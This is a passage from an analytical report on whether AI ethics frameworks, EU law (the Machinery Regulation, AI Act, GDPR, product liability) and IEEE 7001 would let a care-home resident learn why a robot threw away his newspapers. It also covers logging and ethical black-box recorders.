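The father mainly wants the third answer. NIST's terms are useful because they show that a complete log of events may not answer his question. They may also confuse buyers, since a supplier who advertises an "interpretable" robot could mean NIST's sense or the more usual one, that a person can follow its workings unaided. None of the three questions is about norms, so the robot could answer all of them without disclosing that it had no rule about residents' property.

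NIST is revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those deletions need not affect the three definitions, but other revisions could.

### Frameworks that take the goal as given

None of these four frameworks addresses how a system interprets an instruction, and one likely reason is how they define AI. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's glossary describes systems that are "given a complex goal", perceive their surroundings, interpret the data they collect and choose the best action for reaching the goal. Under this definition, somebody else has already settled the goal. That fits a robot told to put used tissues in the bin, but a robot told to clear out the junk must first work out what the goal is, which is the step it got wrong with the newspapers.

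The OECD's definition is broader. It allows an AI system to have "explicit or implicit objectives" and says the system infers from its input how to produce outputs, including decisions that affect physical surroundings. The OECD revised the definition in 2023 to make clear that input may come from people as well as machines. The daughter's command is therefore an input, so the clause on "sources of data/input" covers it. But the father would learn little from hearing her command repeated, because it fits all three readings.

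Someone who wanted to help him could find support in the broader terms. The assessment list includes a question about whether users learn the "purpose, criteria and limitations" of a decision, and the robot's standard for "junk" is a criterion. The OECD's "factors" and "logic" could also cover it. The frameworks therefore allow the right explanation without clearly requiring it. Adding a question to the assessment list about whether developers can show what meaning the system gave to an instruction, and whose standard it applied, would close most of this gap. A care home could put the same question in its contract with the supplier.

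### Texts about robots

*How to integrate thousands of humanoid robots in the near future* (2026) is the online background to an opinion by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), through which employers, unions and other groups advise the EU's institutions. Although it is specifically about robots, it doesn't mention explanations or spoken instructions. The EESC is mainly concerned with how European industry can take the lead, and is interested in the technology partly because the population is ageing. It also undertakes to address the legal, ethical and moral implications and the effects on workers, but its opinions are only advisory.

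Bodies that represent workers have been more specific about transparency. In a separate opinion, the EESC states that AI systems that influence work must be transparent and explainable. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, wants human oversight, transparency and accountability to remain central principles for AI-powered machinery. It worries about surveillance at work and algorithmic control that replaces workers' own voice, among other things. These demands could help a nurse whose rounds the robot disrupts or whose movements it records, but they help the father less because he lives in the building and doesn't work there.

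Outside Europe, South Korea has had a binding law, the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. One of its principles is that affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. Businesses that provide "high-impact" AI, in fields such as healthcare, hiring and credit, must also have measures for explaining results and their main criteria. Explaining the criteria would help in a dispute about what counts as junk, but a robot that tidies bedrooms may not count as high-impact. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on cooperation and sets no penalties.

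AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes China's approach to humanoid robots as largely industrial. The approach combines mass production, government coordination, open innovation platforms and work on international standards, and treats the robots as future infrastructure for both care and manufacturing. If Chinese firms supply many of the robots in European care homes, the standards they help write could affect what those robots record. AK Europa warns that Europe may let industrial competition override social, labour-law and ethical concerns.

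The table compares the texts on four points. The EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation, which do bind, are left out.

| Text | Does it cover a single decision? | Does it reach the person affected? | Does it mention how instructions are interpreted? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-Level Expert Group on AI, guidelines and list | Yes | In principle, but the two explainability questions cover only users | No | No |
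| OECD, 2024 text | Yes, with plain information "where feasible and useful" | Yes | No, though a command counts as input | No |
| UNESCO | Yes, if it affects rights and freedoms | Yes, with a review by a member of staff | No | No |
| NIST | Yes | Partly, since its "why" is aimed at users | No | No |
| EESC, background on humanoid robots | No | Only through general ethical questions | No | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | Yes, as a general principle | No, though "criteria" could cover it | Yes |

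### When transparency conflicts with other principles

Explaining a decision fully can require a lot of observation. The robot counted the newspapers as junk partly because nobody had moved them for two weeks, which it could know only by observing the father's room for that long. The High-Level Expert Group on AI lists both the logging of decisions and data minimisation (collecting no more personal data than necessary). A care home that deleted the robot's images every night would protect his privacy but lose some of the evidence behind the decision. It could reduce the conflict by deleting the pictures but keeping a short written entry for each discarded object, with its label and the reasons for it.

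Answers can also reveal too much. If the robot has orders to keep visitors away from the father and one asks why, the true answer may be that he has dementia and strangers frighten him. *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering*, by Kunze, Gunes and colleagues, proposes handling this by switching the body of knowledge the system can search according to who is asking. The robot would answer spoken or typed questions from its store of knowledge and a secure data recorder. In the paper's example, a robot arm has injured someone, and an investigator learns by asking questions that a person entered the workspace at 10:29 and that the arm detected unusual forces at 10:34.

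In the care home, a visitor might learn only that the staff had asked for quiet, while the manager could see the entry in the care plan. This limits who sees the information, but not how much the robot collects. Kunze and colleagues also concede they can't guarantee that the language model producing the answers reasons correctly from the facts it retrieves. And if the recorder never stored the reason for the "junk" label, no one can recover it by asking the robot questions.

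Safety is a reason both to disclose information and to withhold it. Details of how a model works can help someone attack it, and the assessment list covers attacks that trick a model into misclassifying things or extract information about its training data. But people need information to prevent harm. The OECD wants people to be able to override a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, and the father can do this only if he knows what the robot is about to do. The principle doesn't settle who may use the override. If he can stop the robot for any reason, he can also stop it from removing mouldy food.

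The daughter and her father both have a claim to autonomy. The High-Level Expert Group on AI wants AI to support "the user's agency", and a robot that obeys the daughter does this at her father's expense. If the robot told him beforehand what it would do, he could object, but a soothing explanation might still persuade him to give way. The group includes a question about the risk of manipulation, but the question refers to users.

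When principles conflict, all four general frameworks prescribe a way to decide instead of ranking them. The High-Level Expert Group on AI has the most detailed procedure, which is to identify the interests and values involved, acknowledge the conflict, assess the risks to safety and to ethical principles, including fundamental rights, and document the reasons for the choice. The OECD treats its principles as complementary and asks for transparency that suits the context. UNESCO asks for transparency to be balanced with privacy, safety and security in a way that suits the context and impact. NIST notes that interpretability can conflict with privacy and leaves the organisation to make a choice it can justify.

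This is reasonable, since no fixed ranking would work for both a flu outbreak and a pile of newspapers. Its weakness is that the organisation weighs its own interests along with everyone else's. The care home could decide that explanations take too much staff time, document that decision carefully and never show it to residents. The procedure would protect the father better if he could read the reasons and dispute them.

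### The objection to "human-centric" AI

The EU calls its approach to AI human-centric, meaning that human values come first. In *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Krištofík (2026) argues that both the expert group's work and the AI Act depend on an outdated division between humans and machines, and that this prevents the Act from achieving its own goals. Krištofík would extend legal protection to non-human actors and the environment, and maintains that this would protect human values more fully.

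Part of this criticism applies to the care home example. It is hard to say whether a person or a machine decided the newspapers were junk, because the daughter's wording, the training data and the engineers' choices all contributed. A rule written for one human decision-maker using a tool would not cover much of what happened.

Defenders can reply that the frameworks are less narrow than the criticism implies. The High-Level Expert Group on AI says "other sentient beings and the environment" should count as stakeholders, and the OECD added environmental sustainability to its principles in 2024. Defenders can also argue that someone has to be held responsible for the loss. The care home and the manufacturer can compensate the father, but the robot can't, and both might welcome a theory that let them shift some of the blame to it. Krištofík could fairly respond that protecting non-human actors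 doesn't make them liable for anything.

It is unclear whether either side would tell the father anything different about his newspapers. He has a more basic problem with the human-centric approach, because he and his daughter are both human but the two explainability questions mention only users. Adding "and subjects" to those questions would help him more than a new theory of regulation would.

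## What does European law require of a robot?

Apart from South Korea's Act, the texts in the previous section are voluntary. European Union law is enforceable, but its rules on explanation are spread across several statutes. Machinery law governs how manufacturers design the robot. The AI Act, which drew on the guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, governs AI systems in general. Data protection law covers what the robot records about people, and product liability law covers the damage it does. The provision closest to the father's complaint is in machinery law, in a list of rules about reducing strain on operators, rather than in the AI Act, where he might expect it.

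### "What it is going to do and why"

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to Certifico, an Italian technical information service. Annex III sets out the essential health and safety requirements that manufacturers must meet before they put a machine on the EU market. Section 1.1.6(g) requires them, where relevant, to adapt certain autonomous machines so that each one responds to people appropriately, in words or gestures, and gives operators an understandable account of the actions it plans, including "what it is going to do and why".

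The rule's timing suits the care home, because a robot that announced "I'm going to put the newspapers in the recycling because they look like junk" would give someone a chance to stop it. But the rule covers only planned actions, so it no longer helps once the newspapers are in the bin. It also doesn't specify how much the "why" must contain. "Because you asked me to clear the room" is true and easy to understand, and it might be enough, although it omits how the robot interpreted "junk" and whose standard it applied.

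Section 1.1.6 covers ergonomics and is meant to minimise the discomfort, fatigue and physical and psychological stress that operators face. A court would therefore probably interpret point (g) in terms of what an operator needs to work without strain, rather than a resident's need to protect his belongings.

Annex III's general principles weaken the duty further. A requirement applies only when the corresponding hazard exists under the conditions the manufacturer foresees, or in foreseeable abnormal situations. The annex defines risk in terms of injury or damage to health, so losing some newspapers is not in itself a risk, even though the Regulation's opening article mentions protecting property "where appropriate". Arguably, the daughter suffers stress if she can't tell what the robot will do with her father's things, but a manufacturer assessing the robot's risks is more likely to think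 of the arm hitting someone.

The general principles also allow for the state of the art. If current technology can't achieve a requirement's objective, the manufacturer must come as close as possible. A company could use this to defend a vague or unreliable explanation from a learned model, but it would still have to use the best method available, so the standard it must meet should rise as methods improve.

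### Does the father count as an operator?

Annex III defines an operator as anyone "installing, operating, adjusting, maintaining, cleaning, repairing or moving" the machine. The daughter probably qualifies, since people operate this robot by speaking commands. A nurse who pushes it out of the way also qualifies. The father, sitting within reach of the arm, is an "exposed person", someone wholly or partly in a danger zone.

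It would be hard to count a care-home resident as an "operator", because the same sentence in point (g) requires the machine to respond appropriately to *people* but communicate its plans to *operators*. The resident's best argument comes from recital 11 of the Machinery Regulation, under which manufacturers should allow for consumers' limited knowledge of machinery, including when the machine normally provides a service to a consumer. That describes the resident well, but recitals only guide interpretation, and this one doesn't change the definition of an operator.

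He might become an operator by giving the robot an order himself, such as "Leave those alone." Otherwise, whether he learns of the plan depends on how the manufacturer has the robot deliver it. He will hear it if the robot tells his daughter aloud, but the robot may also comply with the rule by sending the message to her phone without telling him anything.

### The dispute over "self-evolving" machines

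Point (g) covers only machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that manufacturers design to work with varying levels of autonomy. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A narrow reading includes only machines that keep learning after sale, while a broad one also includes machines whose models stay fixed after training, as most language models in robots do.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, defends the broad reading. It argues that a system is covered if its behaviour came from learning, regardless of when the learning took place. A trained network can respond unpredictably to a new situation even if its parameters no longer change. Intertek also points out that most AI systems in use have fixed parameters, so the narrow reading would exclude most of what the rules seem to be for. The argument is sensible, although Intertek sells assessments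 of AI systems and would gain from the broad reading.

The Regulation's text gives some support to the narrow reading. Manufacturers must assess hazards that may arise during the machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests that the behaviour can change after sale. Annex III restricts changes to a machine's settings or rules during its "learning phase". Recital 12 describes advanced machines that can learn to perform new actions and become more autonomous. But under the same recital, the Regulation should cover the safety risks of new digital technologies, and those risks remain after training ends.

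The care-home robot might qualify even on the narrow reading. If its language model is fixed but it stores notes on what each resident likes to keep, its behaviour changes with use, which could count as "partially" self-evolving. The law would then require a robot to announce its plans if it remembers residents' wishes but not if it forgets them, which seems the wrong way round.

Official guidance hasn't settled what "self-evolving" means. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an expert group approved the first four chapters of the Commission's guide on 5 November 2026, covering cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The editors had not yet fully agreed on the draft about AI-based safety functions. Even the finished guide will not be binding, as the Commission confirmed in the draft minutes of the *10th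 meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). A court may eventually have to decide the definition.

### Records for the authorities, confirmation for the operator

Section 1.2.1 requires software-based safety systems in machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data on their safety-related decisions. The data must remain available for one year. CEMA, which represents makers of agricultural machinery, understands this to mean storing data each time the safety software takes a decision. The sole purpose of these records is to show a national authority, after a reasoned request, that the machine complies with Annex III.

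The record would probably show that the arm slowed when the father leaned forward, but it would not show why the robot labelled his newspapers as junk, unless the manufacturer had treated that label as a safety matter. A separate log, which manufacturers must keep for five years, covers interventions and versions of the safety software. Authorities can also ask for source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. That is useful for a robot with written rules, but the code alone would reveal little about how a robot that runs on a neural network interpreted "junk".

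Section 1.2.1 also requires these machines to stay within their defined task and movement space. Whether a robot complies could therefore depend on how the manufacturer defines its task. A robot that throws out newspapers has exceeded the task "discard food waste and used tissues", but arguably not the task "tidy residents' rooms".

Section 1.2.2 may be more useful for value-laden commands, although its drafters seem to have had buttons and levers in mind. If one control device can trigger several different actions, the machine must clearly display the action it will perform and, where necessary, wait for confirmation. A microphone connected to a language model is an extreme example of such a device. The daughter's sentence could trigger at least three different actions, so the robot would have to display something like "Put three stacks of newspapers in the recycling. Confirm?" She could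 then see how it had interpreted her request and correct it before it acted. The rule applies to machinery in general, so the argument about "self-evolving" doesn't affect it.

A manufacturer could object that a microphone isn't a control device. The Regulation doesn't define the term, and several of the accompanying rules suit only hardware, such as those requiring that the device's movement be consistent with its effect and that the device withstand foreseeable forces. Like the rest of Annex III, the duty also applies only where there is a hazard. If the robot asks the daughter for confirmation, she may simply say yes.

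A robot for private homes might be exempt from all these rules. The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment. Recital 18 gives the example of washing machines with Wi-Fi. A manufacturer that sold a one-armed robot only for private homes could argue that it is a household appliance, though this is debatable. The exclusion would be much harder to claim for a robot designed for professional use in care homes.

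### What the AI Act gives to whom

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Article 6(1) adds AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party assessment before sale. A robot that counts as high-risk would normally do so under Article 6(1).

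Articles 12, 13 and 14 set requirements for high-risk systems:

- **Article 12** requires a system to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. The provider, which is the company that puts the system on the market, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. So must the deployer, the organisation using the system, which here is the care home.
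- **Article 13** requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, where applicable, the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. Those in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

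These articles would help the care manager considerably, because she could find out what the robot can explain and appoint someone with the power to stop it. The father can't request anything under them, so he benefits only if the manager uses the information on his behalf.

Article 50 does cover the resident. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Act's recitals add that providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. This could matter to a resident who thinks a nurse is speaking through the robot. But the resident whose newspapers were taken would learn only that the robot uses AI, not why it took them.

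Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation under the Act itself. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If a public authority used AI to assess whether the father qualified for a place in the home, he could probably invoke this right. He can't invoke it over his newspapers, because Annex III doesn't list tidying bedrooms.

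### How the Digital Omnibus moved machinery

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It left the wording of Articles 12, 13, 14 and 86 unchanged and changed only the paragraph of Article 50 on codes of practice. But it changed when the high-risk rules start to apply and how they cover robots.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, apart from a short extension for some systems that generate synthetic content. Article 86 formally applies from that date too, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the classification rules begin to apply in December 2027.

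The more important change for robots is in Annex I of the AI Act, which lists EU product laws in two sections. Products under the laws in Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For products under Section B, such as aircraft and cars, those requirements apply through later measures under the product laws. The Digital Omnibus deletes machinery from Section A and adds the Machinery Regulation to Section B.

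As a result, Articles 12, 13 and 14 of the AI Act, on logs, transparency and oversight, will not apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary laws that the European Parliament or the Council can block. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those three articles, and its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery law has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

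The list of what the delegated acts must reflect omits Article 26, which sets duties for deployers such as the care home. Under that article, an employer must tell workers before it introduces a high-risk system at their workplace, so the nurses may lose a right to information that they would otherwise have had in 2028. Member States could fill this gap, because the Machinery Regulation lets them make rules to protect people using machines.

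Under the amended Article 2(2), only a few provisions of the AI Act apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 50 isn't one of them either. On a literal reading, from August 2028 the Act would not require people to be told that a high-risk robot uses AI, but would require it for a lower-risk robot. The drafters may not have intended this, and the delegated acts could fix it.

Robots that are medical devices or toys remain in Section A, so the AI Act will apply to them directly from 2 August 2028 if they meet the conditions for high-risk AI. A robot that helps patients exercise after a stroke might count as a medical device. If it also counts as machinery, it could fall under laws from both sections, which is likely to cause disputes. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where Section A product laws already give equal or better protection than the AI Act, and it can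 limit the Act's requirements in those cases.

### Is reading a command a safety function?

All of this depends on whether the robot's AI is high-risk, which it can be only if it has a link to safety and the product needs third-party assessment. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, such assessment is compulsory for six categories. These include safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour, so the unresolved dispute about that term also affects which components need assessment. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) advise the independent bodies that carry out these assessments. When a machine has a built-in learning safety system, they should assess only that system, not the whole machine.

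A care-home robot that uses a trained network to detect people and stop its arm could therefore be high-risk. A robot that uses a conventional laser scanner and fixed rules to stop probably isn't, however its language model interprets commands. Assessors would examine how the first robot detects people, but they wouldn't normally examine how either robot interprets "junk".

The Digital Omnibus makes this more likely by narrowing the definition of a safety component. AI has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of assistance, automation or convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

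The father could also argue that the software is a safety component because its failure endangers property, but this argument is weak. The definition does cover components whose failure endangers "the health and safety of persons or property". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) counts incorrect outputs as failures and loss of property as harm to it, so software that mistakes treasured newspapers for junk might qualify. But the draft excludes purely financial loss and inconvenience without a safety hazard, and the Commission published it before the Omnibus became law. The new exception for dangerous failures mentions only health and safety.

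The question is harder for a vision-language-action model, because the network that decides what is junk also moves the arm past the father's face. Its manufacturer could hardly claim that it serves convenience "solely", and a failure could injure someone. If such a model is high-risk, the delegated acts might require logs and instructions for the whole model, including the part that interprets commands. Manufacturers who want to avoid these requirements have a reason to keep the safety functions separate, which would also be good engineering.

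The draft guidelines suggest that a home robot may not count as high-risk AI. A robot covered by radio-equipment law stays in Section A, but its manufacturer can generally assess its safety without a third party, and the robot would then not meet one of the conditions for high-risk AI. Under the Omnibus, a third-party check required only because of radio interference won't satisfy that condition either. The father might therefore have less legal protection when using a robot at home than in the care home, although Article 50 would still apply.

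### Was the change a good idea?

The European Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The main argument for regulating AI in machines through machinery law is that manufacturers would otherwise have had to apply two overlapping sets of rules to one machine. About 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, according to the Machinery Regulation's recitals, and many have no lawyer who specialises in AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) calls the result a single main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Another argument is that the people who assess machines know how machines injure people. Machinery law also already has a rule on communicating what a machine will do and why, which the AI Act lacks.

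The Digital Omnibus itself contains an argument against the change. Recital 37 states that the AI Act adds to product laws "without duplicating them", while recital 42 justifies moving machinery because applying both laws "might lead to overlaps". If recital 37 is right, the case for the move is weaker. The Commission could also have dealt with real overlaps through its new power to limit individual requirements, as the Omnibus does for medical devices and toys.

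A more serious objection is that the new rules may be too narrow. The AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, but the delegated acts will add "health and safety requirements" to a health and safety law. That purpose covers a log that helps to explain an injury, but it may not cover one that explains why a robot overrode a resident's wishes. The Commission is supposed to ensure protection consistent with the AI Act and could write broad requirements for logs and transparency, but nobody can be sure that it will. The delays that led to the Omnibus are also a reason to worry that it will miss the deadline.

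The change looks reasonable for manufacturers and slightly bad for nurses. It makes little difference to the father, because Articles 12 to 14 never gave him a right to an explanation.

### Data protection and the right to ask

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is more useful to him. Under Article 15, he can ask the care home for a copy of the personal data it holds about him. This probably includes pictures of him in his room, and it may also include an entry such as "newspapers, room 12, unmoved for two weeks, labelled junk", since that concerns an identifiable man's belongings and habits. He doesn't have to show a significant effect on him. But if the robot never recorded the reason for the label, the request won't produce one. The home may also have to protect other people's data, such as a recording of his daughter's voice.

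Article 22 goes further and generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. In such cases the person can receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 judgment about credit scoring, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice held that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, in a form they can understand. A complex formula isn't enough, but the Court suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A similar explanation for the father would be that a note in his care plan would have saved his newspapers.

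The father would struggle to show that Article 22 applies. The usual examples of significant effects are refusals of credit or a job. Destroying a man's collection might qualify, since it affects his property, but binning an old carton would not. The care home could also say that the daughter made the decision and the robot carried it out. The father could reply that she never mentioned newspapers. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, labelling the newspapers "junk" might itself be the decision, because everything afterwards followed from it. No court seems to have applied this reasoning to a household robot. In November 2025, the Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a separate package on data law.

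### Product liability and the evidence

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that manufacturers put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product. Anyone who suffers damage can claim compensation from the manufacturer, so it doesn't matter that the father never operated the robot. Damage includes the destruction of property, unless the owner used it exclusively for work. The new directive drops the previous one's €500 minimum for property damage, which helps someone whose old newspapers have little market value. Whether he can recover anything for their sentimental value depends on national law.

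The father would have to show that the robot was defective, meaning that it didn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect, and it is uncertain whether he could. The manufacturer could argue that throwing away the wrong papers is poor service, not a lack of safety. The father could reply that the Directive covers destroyed property, and that people can reasonably expect a care robot not to destroy residents' belongings on a guess.

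Under the Directive, once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence clearly. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to disprove this. A company that can't explain how its robot interpreted a command therefore runs a legal risk, even where no other law requires an explanation.

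These rules may conflict with the Machinery Regulation, which requires manufacturers to keep records of safety decisions "exclusively" to prove compliance to authorities. One could argue that a court handling a compensation claim therefore cannot use those records, but "exclusively" could also limit only what the Regulation itself demands. The Directive doesn't cover claims against the care home, which depend on its contract with the father and on national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

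### The care-home robot

The rules that apply to the newspapers depend partly on when the robot went on the market. If the care home bought it in autumn 2026, data protection law and Article 50 apply, but the Machinery Regulation and the new liability rules do not. All four apply to a robot that went on the market in March 2027, and the table assumes the robot went on the market then or later.

| Who asks | What they could get | From whom | From when |
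|---|---|---|---|
| Father | A copy of the data about him, possibly including the "junk" label | Care home | Already |
| Father | The logic behind the decision, if a court treats the disposal as a significant automated decision | Care home | Already, but doubtful |
| Father | Relevant evidence in a form he can understand, as part of a plausible claim in court | Manufacturer | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
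| Daughter, as operator | What the robot is about to do and why, if it counts as self-evolving | Manufacturer, through the robot's design | 20 January 2027 |
| Father, nurse or visitor | The fact that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | Manufacturer, through the robot's design | 2 August 2026, perhaps ending in August 2028 for high-risk machinery |
| Care manager | Logs and information for interpreting the robot's output, if it is high-risk | Manufacturer | By 2 August 2028, through delegated acts |
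| National authority | Records of safety decisions, and the programming logic if needed | Manufacturer | 20 January 2027 |

Of the people in the table, only the daughter could learn the robot's reason before it acts, and she wants the room cleared. The father's most practical step is to ask the care home in writing for the data about him, including any entry about his newspapers and any recorded reason for discarding them. The recycling lorry comes the next morning, but the home normally has one month to reply and can take two more if the request is complex.

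## How do technical standards make transparency testable?

The Machinery Regulation does not specify how much a robot's "why" must contain. A technical standard can fill this gap by describing a feature precisely enough for an assessor to check whether a robot has it. Published principles are rarely that precise. Winfield and colleagues cite a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines included transparency, more than any other principle, but they complain that each set defines it differently and vaguely. A care home could therefore buy a robot advertised as "transparent" and be unable to tell whether the claim was true.

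People can test a system's transparency by checking what it allows them to find out. After an accident, for example, an investigator may have a detailed timeline or may be unable to discover anything about the cause. Because no instrument can measure transparency, IEEE 7001 defines levels from 0 to 5, each tied to a feature that a robot either has or lacks. An assessor can then check whether the robot has, for instance, a function that answers "Why did you just do that?" instead of having to judge whether it is transparent enough.

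### The levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE (2022), an international association of engineers, published the standard as IEEE 7001-2021 in March 2022 and lists it as active, with no revision under way. Its scope includes assisted-living robots, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The standard has a separate scale for each of the five groups it is meant to inform. The table gives the levels for users and accident investigators as Winfield and colleagues summarised them from the 2021 draft.

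| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual describing how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records and plays back the scene around the robot |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
| 3 | A spoken or written answer to "Why did you just do that?" | A log that follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
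| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if...?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined in the draft | Tools for visualising the log |

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) defines level 5 for users as continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation. The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also meet the three levels below it, but the levels for users are not, so a robot could answer "why" questions without having a manual.

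The drafters deliberately set the higher levels above what was common practice at the time. In 2021, getting robots to answer "why" and "what if" questions was a research problem. Language models now make it easy to build a robot that answers both, but its answers may not be true.

For bystanders, level 1 requires a robot to make clear that it is a machine, and level 2 adds information about its sensors and the data it stores. Certifiers get documents showing how the manufacturer tested the design and, at level 3, a simulation of the robot. The levels for lawyers concern the company more than the robot, starting with certified quality management and rising through an ethical risk assessment and ethical governance to complete audit trails.

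A robot complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a user manual is enough. Winfield and colleagues accept that claiming compliance without giving further detail would be misleading, and they want manufacturers to report the level reached for every group. The levels a robot should reach depend on the harm it could do.

They illustrate this with a fictional company designing a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes. The company chooses levels 1 and 2 for users and has to justify leaving out levels 3 and 4. Its reason is that the robot has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. That is sensible for a vacuum cleaner, but a robot that accepts spoken commands can do far too many things for lights to explain.

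### Grading the care-home robot

Suppose the care-home robot comes with a printed manual, which the home gives to residents and their families. An app on the daughter's phone answers the question "Why did you just do that?" A recorder in the robot stores camera images, commands, arm movements and the planner's decisions in a format the manufacturer invented.

The daughter clearly has levels 1 and 3. Before assigning her father a level, the assessor must decide which group he belongs to. Winfield and colleagues use a vulnerable person living with a care robot as their example when they discuss what users need, so he should count as a user even though he gave no command. This is better than his position under the Machinery Regulation, where he is probably not an operator. But he has only level 1, because he can't use the app.

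The robot meets transparency level 2 for the investigator. Its recorder stores decisions, but it doesn't meet level 3 because that level also requires the log to follow an open or industry standard.

| Person | Grade | What they can learn about "junk" |
|---|---|---|
| Father | 1 | How the robot usually behaves when it tidies |
| Daughter | 1 and 3 | A reason for discarding the newspapers, after the event |
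| Accident investigator | 2 | The command, pictures of the room, and how the arm moved |

A manufacturer might not produce this table. The published example assessments have one row for all users. In that row the robot would score levels 1 and 3, and the father's lower grade would not appear. A care home should ask for separate rows for the people who command the robot and the people who live with it.

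Level 3 is the first level at which users could find out how the robot interpreted "junk" on this occasion, but only after it has thrown the newspapers away. Level 4 would help more, because the daughter or a nurse could ask beforehand, "What would you do if I told you to clear out the junk?" and correct the answer.

At level 2, an investigator can see that the robot binned the newspapers after the daughter's command, but can't tell whether it judged them to be junk or mistook them for empty cartons. A level 3 log would include a decision such as "discard newspapers", which shows the interpretation the robot chose. The log doesn't have to include the reason for that decision until level 4.

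Even level 4 might not be enough, depending on what counts as a high-level decision. If the manufacturer counts only the planner's choices, the entry could read "discard item 4, reason: junk" and omit the label the image software assigned. The care home could prevent this by stating in its contract that labelling an object as rubbish is a high-level decision.

### A flight recorder for robots

When Winfield and colleagues described the draft, no general standard existed for robot logs, so it was hard for any robot to reach level 3 for investigators. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presented a first draft of a standard for these logs. An ethical black box is the robot equivalent of a flight recorder. It stores time-stamped data from the sensors and motors, along with the robot's decisions and, ideally, the reasons for them.

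Data flows only from the robot to the recorder so that recording can't affect the robot's behavior. The researchers also want the recorder to help robots answer "why" questions, but they admit that a robot consulting its own recorder would break the one-way rule. A separate program that answered questions from a copy of the data would probably avoid this problem.

The draft suggests recording data from the motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, and a camera image every ten seconds or less often. The recorder stores commands and replies whenever they occur. Ten seconds is long enough for the arm to lift a stack of newspapers and drop it in a bin, so the care-home robot should also save an image each time it decides what to do with an object.

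When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. A recorder that holds 100,000 records and writes one every two seconds would fill up in about 56 hours. If the robot took the newspapers on Friday afternoon and the father complained on Monday morning, the records of it would already have been overwritten. The Machinery Regulation's one-year rule wouldn't help him, because it covers only safety-related decisions.

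To reconstruct how the robot read the daughter's command, an investigator would need more than the draft provides:

| What to record | In the 2022 draft? | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
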